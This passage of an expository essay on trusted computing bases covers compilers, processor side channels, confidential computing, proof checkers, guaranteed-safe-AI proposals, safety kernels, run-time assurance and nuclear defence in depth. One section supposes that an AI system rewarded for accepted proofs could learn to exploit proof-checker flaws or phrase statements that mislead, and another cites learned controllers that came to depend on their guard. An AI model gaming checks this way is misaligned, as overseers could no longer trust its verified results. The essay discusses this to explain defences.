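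Translation validation deals with Thompson's attack more directly. If a corrupt compiler added a back door to seL4, the binary would no longer behave as the C code does, and the proof would fail. But the validation tools are compiled programs too, so an attacker could in principle corrupt them to accept the altered kernel, although this is much harder than corrupting one compiler.

### The processor

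The processor is the layer below the binary, and it can cause even correct software to fail. In January 2018 researchers published two families of attack, Meltdown and Spectre, which exploit the way fast processors work ahead. The processor guesses the result of a slow check or an undecided branch in the program and carries on, then discards the work if the guess was wrong. The discarded work still leaves traces in the cache, the small fast memory close to the processor, and another program can detect them by timing its own memory accesses.

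Meltdown let an ordinary program on many processors read the kernel's memory, which the hardware was supposed to forbid. Spectre made a correct program reveal secret data by processing it while the processor was running instructions it had wrongly predicted would come next. A processor's specification, on which programmers and proofs rely, covers the results of instructions but not how long they take. Every instruction gave the right result, so the processors met their specification, but people had wrongly assumed that it described everything a program could observe.

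seL4's confidentiality proof has the same boundary. The seL4 Foundation states that it covers storage channels inside the kernel but not timing channels, the two types of covert channel that the Orange Book distinguished. Researchers are now trying to extend it. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, reports that the attempt to prove the absence of timing leaks relies entirely on a new contract between hardware and software. Chip makers would have to keep that contract, so the proof would turn an unstated assumption into an explicit one without removing it.

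### Hardware in someone else's building

A company that rents computers for its AI systems also depends on whoever runs those computers. Confidential computing is meant to remove this dependence. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the operator's software cannot read. Through remote attestation, the processor also signs a statement of which code is running there, which the customer can check before sending secrets. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) compares six such platforms, including one from Nvidia that extends the protection to the graphics processors that run large models.

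The customer now has to trust the chip's manufacturer, design and firmware, and the secrecy of its signing keys. In October 2025 academic researchers published *TEE.fail*, which showed that the customer also has to trust whoever has custody of the machine not to tamper with it. With physical access to a server, they obtained secret keys from current Intel and AMD platforms, in some cases including the keys that sign attestations. Those keys also undermined the attestation of AI workloads on Nvidia's graphics processors, which relies on the main processor's protected environment. Intel and AMD both regard such physical attacks as outside what the products promise.

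Cloud operators have custody of every server they rent out. Unmitigated Risk's *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate* concludes that cloud hardware can support narrow claims, such as that a particular program signed a particular certificate, but cannot keep data from a determined operator. The author is building a product on this principle and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the conclusion follows from the manufacturers' own stated threat model. Forough and colleagues are more hopeful about targeted uses, though they find no established framework that protects an AI agent from end to end. If a system must guarantee that the operator never sees the data, its TCB still includes the operator's physical conduct.

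### The rising price of trusted code

The same essay quotes the security researcher Dino Dai Zovi, who argues that if AI makes vulnerabilities 10 to 100 times easier to find and exploit, unnecessary code becomes 10 to 100 times as great a liability. Defenders should therefore prioritize smaller TCBs.

At one fault per thousand lines, a TCB of 10,000 lines has 10 faults and a TCB of a million lines has 1,000. If attackers exploit one fault in a thousand each year, the small TCB suffers 0.01 successful attacks a year and the large one suffers 1. If exploitation becomes ten times easier, the figures rise to 0.1 and 10. The large TCB still suffers a hundred times as many attacks, but its extra 990,000 lines now account for almost ten attacks a year instead of about one. An organization that could once postpone removing those lines may no longer be able to.

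Dai Zovi states the multiplier as a supposition, but there is some evidence for its direction. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, describe Anthropic's own model as "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Schneier (2026), in *Entries Tagged "vulnerabilities"*, reports that Microsoft fixed about 972 vulnerabilities in September 2026, after a then-record 570 two months earlier.

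Those fixes also weaken the argument, because defenders can use the same tools, and each fix removes a fault that an attacker might have found. Whether the number of faults falls depends on how quickly users install the fixes and how many faults new code introduces. A large TCB does worse on both counts because it needs more fixes and usually changes more often.

### Proof checkers and untrusted authors

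Proof checking takes the preference for small TCBs further than seL4 does. Finding a proof may take years of ingenuity, but checking one is mechanical because each line must follow from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules. Proof assistants keep these rules in a small core, also called a kernel, and let large, unreliable programs outside it search for proofs. A bug in the search can waste time or produce an argument the core rejects, but it cannot make a false statement pass. Isabelle works this way and can also export a proof for a separate small program to check.

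So a proof's author need not be honest, competent or human. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a proof assistant popular among mathematicians. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. A mathematician has to check those arguments line by line, while Lean's proof checker verifies the others, however the model arrived at them.

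The proof assistant's core must still be right, and researchers have found errors in proof assistants that would let someone prove a falsehood. *Coq Coq Correct!* (Sozeau et al., 2020) reports that Coq, another proof assistant, had averaged one critical bug a year. *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL* (Kunčar and Popescu, 2015) showed that Isabelle, on which the seL4 proof depends, had accepted certain combinations of definitions that led to a contradiction, from which any statement follows. It also showed how to exclude those combinations.

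A person is unlikely to exploit a flaw in a proof checker by accident while proving something else. An AI system trained to produce accepted proofs could learn to do so, because a false proof that the checker accepts would earn the same reward as a real one. One precaution is to run a second checker written by other people, such as Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2024) for Lean. A false proof would then have to exploit a flaw in both checkers.

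### What the statement means

A perfect checker shows only that the formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions. Somebody still has to decide whether the statement expresses what people wanted to know. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. An author who forgets this can write a formula that looks like the intended theorem but means something else, and the checker will accept a proof of it. An author who cares more about acceptance than truth could write such a formula on purpose. The statement and every definition it uses therefore belong to the TCB, and people have to read them.

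Klein and colleagues anticipate a cynic's objection that their proof only shows that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They concede this but answer that the specification is easier to get right. It is a third of the size of the C code when both are written in the same notation, and it uses simpler concepts. Whole classes of programming error, such as writing past the end of an array, cannot occur in it. The team could also test the specification against expectations by proving further theorems about it. This is a strong answer for one kernel with a fixed set of requests.

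### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending the method from programs to AI systems that act in the world. The design has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model, either with certainty or with a stated probability. For example, a certificate might establish that in every world the model allows, the chance of a harmful outcome stays below one in a million.

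The AI system can then be as opaque as any large neural network because it is outside the TCB, just as a Lean proof can be checked without trusting whoever wrote it. The TCB instead contains the checker, the safety specification and the world model, which is likely to be by far the largest of the three. If the real world behaves in a way the model does not allow, harm may occur even with a flawless certificate.

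Andrew Dickson made this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argued that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody has models of biology or human society detailed enough to support strong guarantees about the harms people fear most. Even a good model, he argued, would need measurements of the present state of the world that nobody can make. Composition is a further difficulty, because each component may behave exactly as proven "while the system as a whole remains unpredictable", as Anjana Rajan notes in an abstract in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026).

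Defenders of the proposal can reply that a world model can be inexact as long as the possibilities it allows include the truth. For this reason, Dalrymple and colleagues want models that represent their own uncertainty. The seL4 team took this approach on a small scale. Where they did not want to rely on details of the hardware, they let the model of a device change its state arbitrarily and proved the theorem for every case.

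The more possibilities a cautious model allows, the fewer useful actions anyone can prove safe, until the system can do nothing useful. A cautious model can still leave something out. The seL4 team knew their processors well, had the manufacturers' documentation and listed their assumptions with unusual care, yet one assumption about cache maintenance was wrong for the kernel's entire history until 2026.

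The proposal is therefore most plausible where engineers already have good models and can limit what the AI system controls, for example to the settings of a chemical plant or the flow of power through a grid. For an agent with a shell and an email account, the world model would have to predict what people do with the emails it sends.

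## Safety kernels: simple guards on complex or learned controllers

Verifying even a kernel as small as seL4 took years. The software that flies an aircraft or runs a reactor is often much larger, and a neural network has no readable logic to verify line by line. Engineers who cannot prove such a controller correct can still put a small component between it and the machinery to block commands that would violate a safety property.

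A safety kernel applies the idea of a security kernel to physical safety. Rushby (1989), in *Kernels for Safety?*, concluded that a kernel can guarantee that certain faults of commission never occur. It does this by blocking wrong commands, such as one that would show green to two crossing streams of cars. It cannot make the software outside it issue the right command, so it cannot prevent faults of omission, where the system fails to do something required, such as leaving one street on red all night.

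Ammann (1994), in *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control*, gives Rushby's formal condition as

∀α ∈ op\* : P(α)

Here op is the set of all operations, inside or outside the kernel, op\* is the set of all sequences of those operations, and P is the safety property. The formula means that P holds for every sequence α. As in the seL4 proof, the software outside the kernel may do anything.

The formula also shows why a kernel that only responds to requests cannot prevent faults of omission. In one of the sequences, nobody ever requests a green light. The requirement that every street eventually gets one is false for that sequence, so the kernel cannot guarantee it.

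### A kernel for a traffic light

Ammann tested the idea on traffic lights, which are less simple than they look. A controller takes commands from road sensors, a network, a front panel and emergency vehicles, and its source code can exceed 10 megabytes. His kernel has seven operations, and every change to a light must go through one of them. P combines four rules:

- Of any two conflicting directions, at least one is red, except in the flashing mode used at start-up and after errors.
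- A light may leave red only after the conflicting lights have been red for a set clearance time.
- In normal operation, a light may leave yellow only after a set time.
- After an error, the lights must flash for a minimum period before normal operation resumes.

Ammann proves that a rule holds for every sequence by looking only at the operations that could break it. In normal operation, for example, only one operation takes a light out of yellow, and it checks the elapsed time first.

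He then considers a published controller in which a request from a road sensor could switch a light straight from green to red. Other researchers had found this fault by analysing the code. The kernel would block that switch even if nobody had found the fault.

Traffic engineers also specify a minimum green time, but Ammann leaves it out of P. Cutting a green light short causes no accident, and a controller may need to do it to let an ambulance through. A kernel that enforced the minimum would delay the ambulance.

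A kernel can enforce a property only if it controls every variable in that property. Ammann's kernel controls the commands to the lamps but not the lamps themselves, so a short circuit could light two greens at once even if every command was correct. For this reason, traffic lights already have a separate hardware monitor that checks the actual signals.

This hardware monitor enforces only one general limit, a minimum of 2.6 seconds for the yellow and clearance times combined. If an engineer requires 4 seconds of yellow and 2 of clearance at a fast junction, and a faulty controller allows only 5 seconds in total, the monitor accepts it. The kernel rejects it because it stores the settings for that junction. Ammann recommends keeping both the monitor and the kernel.

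### What any monitor can enforce

Rushby's argument was informal and concerned kernels. In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, gave a proof that covers every monitor that watches a program's steps and stops the program when the next step would break a policy. Such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. The policy has to meet three requirements:

- It judges each run of the program by itself, without comparing it to other possible runs.
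- Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can repair it.
- A run that breaks the policy does so after a finite number of steps.

One enforceable policy is that a program sends no messages after reading a file. The monitor needs a single bit of memory, which it sets at the first read. It then blocks every later attempt to send. Whoever writes the policy must still identify every way the program can send a message, including obscure ones.

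A monitor cannot enforce the policy that every customer who pays receives the service. The seller could always deliver later, so no step definitely breaks the policy. If the monitor stopped the seller's program anyway, the customer would get nothing.

A designer can sometimes substitute a safety property for a guarantee that something will eventually happen. For example, an escrow agent can ensure that the seller never receives the money before delivering. The customer no longer risks paying for nothing, though the service may still never arrive. Researchers have proved that monitors that can hold back and insert actions, as the escrow agent does with the payment, can enforce some properties that are not safety properties.

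Monitors cannot enforce even all safety properties. Suppose a policy forbids waiting more than ten seconds for a shared resource. A run breaks this policy at a definite moment, so the policy is a safety property, but Schneider points out that a monitor cannot enforce it because stopping the program does not stop the clock. If the limit were a number of program steps instead of seconds, the monitor could enforce it. Basin (2012) refined the theory by distinguishing the actions that a monitor can prevent from those that it can only observe.

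The same problem is worse for physical machinery. An aircraft keeps moving after its flight computer stops, so a guard on an aircraft needs something that can take over control.

### The University of Virginia's safety kernel

Some machines do have a simple safe response. In the 1990s John Knight and Kevin Wika at the University of Virginia studied safety kernels on an experimental device for brain surgery. *Development of a Software Safety Process and a Case Study* (Knight, 1993) describes the device. Six superconducting coils around the patient's head pull a small magnet through the brain to a tumour, where it can deliver heat or drugs, while X-ray cameras track it. If the software sends the wrong current to the coils, the magnet can cause serious brain damage.

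Knight and Wika's *Generalized Implementation of Software Safety Policies* identifies 42 safety policies for the device. The table gives five of them and what a kernel would need in order to check each one.

| Policy | What the check relies on |
|---|---|
| The requested coil current must lie between −100 and +100 amperes | The request itself |
| An X-ray source must be off for 0.2 seconds before it switches on | The request and a clock |
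| The total X-ray dose in an operation must stay below 100 millirem | A record of every exposure so far |
| The requested currents must push the magnet within 5 degrees of the desired direction | A model of the magnetic forces |
| If the magnet moves faster than 2.0 mm per second, the coil currents must go to zero | The X-ray images, and the software that finds the magnet in them |

Knight's *Safety Analysis* describes a reversal check for the policy on direction. Calculating the currents needed to produce a desired force is very complex, but calculating the force that given currents produce is simple. The software therefore calculates the force from the proposed currents and compares it with the force the surgeon requested. As with mathematical proofs, whatever produced the answer can then stay outside the TCB.

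The speed limit needs the largest TCB of the five policies. Knight's 1993 report lists returning an outdated image among the possible failures of the X-ray equipment. If the same old image keeps arriving, the magnet appears to be standing still however fast it moves, and the kernel leaves the current on. Another policy sets the currents to zero when the vision system cannot find the magnet, which handles a blank image but not an outdated one, where the magnet is still visible.

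Knight and Wika applied the same method to the university's 2-megawatt research reactor and found 43 policies. For example, the control rods must not come out faster than 1.5 mm per second, and they must drop into the core to shut the reactor down if power exceeds 125% of the maximum. The policies for both machines fitted the same twelve categories. They designed their prototype kernel to enforce the six categories most closely tied to operating the devices, because only a device can injure someone. They judged that adding the rest would bring less benefit, slow the kernel down and make it harder to verify.

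A kernel of this kind cannot prevent every injury. Knight notes that a surgeon might act on a wrongly displayed brain scan. The resulting command could satisfy every limit on current, speed and dose, and the kernel would pass it. Because the kernel checks commands to the coils and X-ray sources, it cannot enforce the requirement that the display show the surgeon the correct image.

Safety kernels are limited in how they can handle faults of omission, in which software fails to take a required action. For example, one reactor policy requires the software to adjust the regulating rod at least once per second. A kernel cannot make faulty software choose the right adjustment or meet the deadline, but it can detect a missed deadline and shut the reactor down. This replaces the original requirement with a weaker one that the kernel can enforce.

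The team built a kernel for the surgical device. Knight reports that they generated it automatically from a formal specification of the policies, and that it performed very well in tests. Like the compiler in the early seL4 proofs, the generator is part of the TCB unless someone checks its output. Wika concluded in his 1995 dissertation, *Safety Kernel Enforcement of Software Safety Policies*, that a kernel can feasibly enforce policies directly related to device operation, even when certain other components fail.

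*A Safety Kernel Architecture* (Wika and Knight, 1994) accepts that a kernel has to run alongside a large amount of unreliable software. If that software can overwrite the kernel or take all the processor's time, the software is part of the TCB. An operating system such as seL4 can isolate the kernel from the software, but it cannot protect the kernel if the processor fails. *Safety Critical Systems Can't Have Single Points of Failure* (2014) therefore recommends a second, independent processor or other device to duplicate or monitor the computation.

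### Simplex: a monitor with a backup controller

Switching off the coils leaves the magnet roughly where it is, but switching off an aircraft's controls is no way to make it safe. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes the Simplex architecture, which adds a second, simpler controller. It works in a loop:

1. The complex controller reads the sensors and proposes a command.
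2. The monitor calculates which states the system could reach before the next check if the command went through.
3. If the backup controller could recover from all of those states, the switch passes the command on.
4. Otherwise, the switch gives control to the backup, which steers the system away from danger.
5. Once there is enough margin again, the switch may return control to the complex controller.

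The monitor needs a description of the states from which recovery is possible. Let *S* be the set of safe states, such as those in which an aircraft is above the ground. The recoverable set *R* is a subset of *S* chosen so that if the backup takes over anywhere in *R*, it keeps the system in *R*. An aircraft 10 m above the ground and diving at 50 m/s is in *S* but not in *R*.

Suppose the system starts in *R*. At each check, if the complex controller's command passes, step 3 ensures that the next state is in *R*. Otherwise, the backup takes over and keeps the system in *R*. The system therefore stays in *R*, and so in *S*, whatever the complex controller proposes. This guarantee has the same form as Rushby's condition, with "the state is in *R*" as the property *P*.

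To find *R*, engineers often use a Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to energy that never rises while the backup is in control. They choose a limit *c* such that every state with a value of *c* or less is safe, and take those states as *R*. In the same way, a ball rolling in a bowl cannot escape if it has too little energy to get over the rim.

The backup can perform worse than the complex controller, as long as engineers understand it better. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a secondary one derived from the older Boeing 747.

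The complex controller is outside the TCB for the property that the system stays in *S*, provided that it cannot alter or delay the other parts. The TCB contains the sensors, the monitor, the switch, the backup, the actuators that carry out the backup's commands, and the mathematical model used to calculate *R*.

### How much height a recovery needs

Take an aircraft that is descending at 50 m/s. Its guard needs 0.5 seconds to react, and the backup can then reduce the rate of descent by 20 m/s every second. With *v* for the rate of descent, *t* for the reaction time and *a* for the deceleration, the height needed is

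*vt* + *v*²/2*a* = 50 × 0.5 + 50²/(2 × 20) = 25 + 62.5 = 87.5 m

The guard must therefore take over at a height of 87.5 m or more. If the altimeter reads 30 m too high, the aircraft is really at 57.5 m when the reading is 87.5 m. The aircraft loses 25 m during the reaction time, which leaves 32.5 m for a manoeuvre that needs 62.5 m. It hits the ground still descending at about 35 m/s, even though the monitor, switch and backup all worked as specified.

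The altimeter is therefore in the TCB. The person who sets it may be too, because many altimeters measure air pressure and need the local sea-level pressure as a setting. Near the ground, a setting about 4 hectopascals too high adds roughly 30 m to the reading.

If engineers know how wrong each input could be, they can make recovery start earlier. The next table shows the altimeter reading at which recovery must begin for different errors.

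| What differs from the design figures | Reading at which recovery must begin |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.5 m |
| The aircraft is descending at 55 m/s | 103.1 m |
| The recovery slows the descent by only 15 m/s each second | 108.3 m |
| The reaction takes 1 second | 112.5 m |
| The altimeter reads 30 m too high | 117.5 m |
| All four | 185.8 m |

To be safe against all four errors at once, the guard has to intervene at more than twice the height calculated from the design figures, so it will often interrupt flights that are in no danger.

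### Learned controllers in flight

Aviation engineers call this kind of arrangement run-time assurance. ASTM International published a standard for it, F3269, for unmanned aircraft in 2017 and extended it to aircraft systems more generally in 2021. The standard describes a complex function surrounded by a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. The 2021 version adds an input manager, which handles the data before the monitor uses it. This addresses the altimeter problem directly, but the input manager also becomes part of the TCB.

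The best-known system of this type guards human pilots. US Air Force F-16s have carried an automatic ground collision avoidance system since 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map and, if the pilot has not reacted by the last possible moment, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it up. The air force credits it with saving more than ten pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness in hard turns. The guard does not need to model the pilot's thinking, so the same argument would apply if a neural network were flying the aircraft.

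In the X-62A, a modified F-16, neural networks have served as the complex controller. Between December 2022 and September 2023, the US defence research agency DARPA and the air force flew it 21 times under the control of machine-learning programs, including in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. The aircraft's older control system takes over if the flight exceeds set limits. Safety pilots were also on board but did not have to intervene during the dogfights.

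These flights show that the arrangement is practical, but they provide little evidence about rare failures. If the chance of an accident were 13% per flight, 21 flights in a row would still pass without one about 5% of the time. The case for safety therefore has to come mostly from analysis of the guard.

Darren Cofer and colleagues used an early version of F3269 in *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020). Their aircraft taxied using a neural network that estimated the aircraft's position from camera images. They added several different monitors around the network and generated critical components from formal specifications. The aircraft stayed safe in their demonstration despite defects in the network. *Flight Test of a Collision Avoidance Neural Network with Run-Time Assurance* (2022), also by Cofer's team, moved from taxiing to tests in the air.

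A learned controller can also adapt to its guard. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Hamilton, Dunlap et al., 2022) compared controllers trained with and without such a guard. Some of those trained with it came to depend on it and behaved less safely when the researchers removed it. The guarantee still holds while the guard works, but the guard may be the only protection, even if engineers hoped that a well-trained controller would provide some too.

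### When no safe state is available

Critics of run-time assurance object that many systems have no safe fallback. A traffic light can flash red and a surgical magnet can stay where it is, but an aircraft has to keep flying, and a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway creates a new danger.

Simplex partly answers this, because its backup needs a safe course of action, which does not have to end in a stop. Engineers can also plan for a gradual loss of function. Rushby (1993), in *Critical System Properties*, explains the phrase "fail-op, fail-op, fail-safe", which means that a system must remain fully operational after each of the first two failures and at least reach a safe state after the third. His example is an aircraft control surface that locks in the neutral position when its control signals no longer produce a clear majority.

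The case for simple guards is weaker when a system needs several of them. Schneider shows that monitors which only stop a program combine well, since running two together enforces both policies. Guards that take action are harder to combine. One guard might pull an aircraft up to avoid the ground while another pushes it down to avoid a second aircraft above. Each could prevent its own collision, but there may be no manoeuvre that prevents both. Engineers therefore have to calculate a recoverable set for both properties, which can be smaller than the overlap of the separate sets. Every additional hazard makes this calculation harder, and a single backup that handles all of them is no longer simple.

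### When the monitor needs a neural network to see

A harder problem arises when the monitor itself depends on machine learning. No simple sensor detects pedestrians, so a car's monitor may rely on a neural network to find them in camera images. The network is then in the TCB for the property that the car never hits a pedestrian, however simple the rest of the code is. The speed limit on the surgical magnet had the same problem without any machine learning.

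Designers can avoid the problem by choosing properties that simple sensors can measure. A guard needs only a satellite receiver and a map to keep a drone inside a field, and only an altimeter to keep it above a minimum height. This keeps the TCB small, but it leaves out many of the accidents people worry about most. For those, the evidence about the network can only be statistical, so the whole guarantee is too.

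Redundant sensors help if they fail separately. Rushby's 1993 survey shows that the number of failures a redundant system can survive also depends on how its units fail. A system with four units can survive three failures if each failed unit simply stops, but it can be sure of surviving only one if a failed unit may do anything, including sending different false values to different recipients. An altimeter that reads 30 m too high is still sending data, so a monitor that checks only for silence will miss the fault.

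In his lecture slides, Rushby (2009) gives an example from flight tests of the X-29, an experimental aircraft. Its software accepted a reading from one air-data probe if it was close enough to the other probes' readings. Engineers had set the tolerance so wide that a completely false reading could pass as correct and make the aircraft unstable. They discovered this in simulation, after 162 flights had been at risk.

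As one remedy, Rushby suggests that each sensor report an interval instead of a single number. If a sensor works, the true value lies inside its interval. Suppose three altimeters report 55–60 m, 56–61 m and 85–90 m, and at most one of them is faulty. The true height must then lie where at least two intervals overlap, between 56 and 60 m, and the monitor can safely assume 56 m. But if two altimeters share the same wrong pressure setting, they will outvote the one that is right.

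### Interventions that cause harm

A guard that intervenes without need can also injure people if it controls an aircraft, whereas a wrong refusal in an office system is usually just a nuisance. On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying to Perth twice pitched nose-down while cruising, injuring 119 people. One of its three air-data units was sending false spikes in the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The flight computers ignored each isolated spike for 1.2 seconds, but they accepted as real a second spike that arrived just as this period ended. Functions meant to protect the aircraft from too steep an angle then pushed its nose down.

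The protective functions on that aircraft were in the TCB for preventing sudden dives while cruising, although they existed to protect other properties. The designers of the F-16 system took this danger seriously enough to rank "do no harm" first among their requirements, followed by "do not impede" the pilot and then "avoid collisions". They chose this order partly because pilots would switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

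Another way to reduce needless interventions is to correct the complex controller's command instead of replacing it. At each moment, a safety filter finds the permitted command that is closest to the one requested. A common rule lets the safety margin *h* shrink only in proportion to what remains of it:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

If α is 0.5 per second, an aircraft with 40 m of spare height may lose that height at no more than 20 m/s, and one with 4 m to spare at no more than 2 m/s. The correction is slight at first and grows as the margin shrinks, so there is no abrupt handover. But the filter has to solve a small optimization problem at every step, which makes it more complex than a switch and harder to verify.

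Neither method removes the trade-off in the altitude table. Engineers can reduce the margin by measuring more accurately, making the guard react faster or modelling the aircraft better. If they reduce it without doing any of these, the guard intervenes less often but prevents fewer accidents.

### The guard as a second layer

Most complex controllers behave well most of the time, so a guard is usually a second layer behind a fairly competent first one. Suppose a learned controller makes a dangerous descent once in 1,000 flight hours, and the guard fails to stop one such descent in 1,000. If these failures are independent, the aircraft crashes about once in a million hours.

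Now suppose the controller and the guard read the same altimeter, and once in 10,000 hours the altimeter reads so high that the controller descends too far and the guard reacts too late. This adds 100 crashes per million hours, for a total of about 101. Even if the guard itself never failed, the total would still be 100. Giving the guard its own altimeter, preferably one that works on a different principle, such as radar, would prevent far more crashes.

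## Nuclear plants: defence in depth and common-cause failure

In reliability engineering, a common-cause failure is the failure of several layers or redundant parts through one shared cause, as when one bad altimeter misleads both a controller and its guard. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, the nuclear industry has led the work on such failures since the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975. The industry had good reason to study them, because its main method of protection depends on layers failing separately.

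Control rods stop a reactor's chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive decay continues to heat the fuel, which melts if it is not cooled. In any emergency, a plant therefore has to stop the chain reaction, remove the heat and confine the radioactive material.

### Five levels and four barriers

The standard account of defence in depth is the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (INSAG-10, 1996). In a water-cooled reactor, four physical barriers separate the radioactive material from the public: the solid fuel, the metal cladding around it, the closed cooling circuit and the containment. An accident can break these barriers one after another, and the five levels of defence exist mainly to protect them.

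| Level | Purpose | Main means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Cautious design; high quality in construction and operation |
| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Control and protection systems; inspection and testing |
| 3 | Control the accidents that the designers planned for | Safety systems such as emergency cooling; accident procedures |
| 4 | Control severe conditions that go beyond the design | Accident management, such as pumping in water from any source |
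| 5 | Reduce the harm from a large release | Emergency response outside the plant, such as evacuation |

Early plants had versions of the first three levels. Engineers added the other two as they studied severe accidents, including the 1979 core melt at Three Mile Island in the United States.

In a reactor, every level of defence after the first deals with a failure that has already begun. A design error that slips through level 1 may later show up as a rising temperature, which a level 2 instrument can detect without anyone knowing about the error. Identical filters in a row all check the same input for the same signs, and if they all miss a harmful input, nothing further limits the damage. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* draws a similar distinction for the fences and locks around a plant. They all serve to detect or delay an intruder, so they are not independent,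 and adding more provides redundancy rather than defence in depth in the nuclear safety sense.

The advisory group calls the independence of the levels a key element. A failure at one level, or at several, should not spread to later levels. Independence also makes a plant's safety easier to measure. If the target is one disaster in a million demands, three independent levels can meet it if each fails once in 100 demands, a rate that engineers can check against experience. A single level would have to fail only once in a million demands, and nobody could observe it for long enough to confirm that rate.

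For some failures, no second level of defence is possible. The IAEA report's example is the sudden rupture of the steel vessel that holds the reactor core. Engineers guard against this with carefully chosen materials, periodic inspections and extra margins of strength. In effect, they accept that the vessel is in the TCB for keeping radioactive material inside the plant, and they gather evidence that it is trustworthy.

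### What the flood disabled at Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off the east coast of Japan. Three of the six reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, a plant run by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), were operating. The IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) describes in detail what followed. The three reactors shut down automatically. The earthquake cut all power from outside the plant, and the emergency diesel generators started in all six units, as designed.

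About 50 minutes after the earthquake, the largest tsunami wave reached 14 to 15 m above sea level and flowed over seawalls built for 5.5 m. The table shows how much redundancy the plant had and how much of it survived.

| Provision | Redundancy | After the wave |
|---|---|---|
| Diesel generators | 13, of which 3 used air cooling and 10 used water | One air-cooled generator still supplied power, at Unit 6 |
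| Seawater pumps | Several, in the open along the shore | Flooded |
| Batteries | A supply in every unit | Lost in Units 1, 2 and 4 within about 15 minutes |
| Cooling that needs no mains or diesel power | Two condenser loops at Unit 1; steam-driven pumps at Units 2 and 3 | None at Unit 1; about 68 hours at Unit 2; two pumps in turn at Unit 3, for 20 and 14 hours |

The water-cooled generators depended on the seawater pumps, so the flood would have stopped them even if the generators themselves had stayed dry. The three air-cooled generators did not need those pumps and appear to have escaped damage, but the water ruined the basement switchgear for two of them. The designers had varied how the generators were cooled, but had still put essential electrical equipment where the same flood could reach it.

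At Unit 1, the operators had just closed a valve to stop the condenser from cooling the reactor too fast, as their procedures required. When the batteries failed, they could not tell which valves were open. Other valves inside the containment had probably closed automatically, as designed, when control power was lost. This helps to seal the containment, but here it also shut off the last means of cooling. Core damage began an estimated four to five hours after the tsunami.

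The operators then turned to level 4. They prepared to pump in water with fire engines, but the engines could deliver it only at reactor pressures below 0.8 megapascals, and the pressure was near 7. To lower it, they had to open relief valves, which needed battery power and compressed air. In its accident guidelines, TEPCO had assumed that both would always be available. The emergency measure depended on the same batteries as the systems it was meant to replace.

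Water first reached the Unit 1 reactor about 12 hours after the wave, when the molten core had probably already broken through the bottom of the vessel. Unit 3's core began to melt after about 43 hours, and Unit 2's after about 76. Hydrogen from the overheated fuel exploded in three reactor buildings, including that of Unit 4, whose reactor contained no fuel. The hydrogen in Unit 4 had come from Unit 3 through a shared ventilation system.

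### The height of a wave

TEPCO's original permit assumed a tsunami of 3.1 m, the height that a wave from the 1960 earthquake in Chile had reached at a port in the same prefecture. The designers took the lack of recorded large earthquakes directly offshore as support for the low figure. In 2009 TEPCO raised its estimate to 6.1 m and lifted the motors of some pumps. A trial calculation from the same period gave a wave of around 15 m for a magnitude 8.3 earthquake off Fukushima. TEPCO asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to review the method behind such estimates, and the review was still going on in March 2011. The company took no interim precautions, and the regulator did not demand any.

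The assumed wave height was therefore the plant's single point of trust. In a fault tree, a wave well above that height is an input to the top OR gate, so it can cause the failure by itself, as can a compromise of the administrator password that three layers share. The people who chose the figure were part of the TCB, as the policy author is in the office-agent example.

The figure mattered so much only because of the layout. If TEPCO had put the switchgear and batteries upstairs or in watertight rooms, the same wave would have destroyed the shore pumps but left the operators with working gauges and valves and some power. The shaking also exceeded the design figures at Units 1 to 5, but the IAEA found no sign that it notably damaged the safety equipment, because the designers had allowed generous margins for earthquakes, though no comparable margin for floods.

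A leak at Unit 1 in 1991 showed that water could reach the emergency power system even without a tsunami. A corroded pipe leaked 20 cubic metres of water an hour, and some of it got into the room that housed the system. TEPCO's later risk studies still left out flooding.

### Why a fourth pump barely helps

Let each pump in a group of *n* fail with probability *p* when needed. A share β of these failures, the beta factor, strikes all the pumps at once, and the rest are independent. The chance that every pump fails is then approximately

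β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)ⁿ

Suppose each of three pumps fails once in 100 demands. If their failures were independent, all three would fail together once in a million demands. With a β of 0.1, the probability that a shared cause disables all three is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and the probability that all three fail independently is 0.009³, or about 0.0000007. All three pumps therefore fail together about once in 1,000 demands, a thousand times as often as if their failures were independent.

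| Identical pumps | Total failures per million demands, if independent | Total failures per million demands, with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 1,081 |
| 3 | 1 | 1,000.7 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 1,000.0 |

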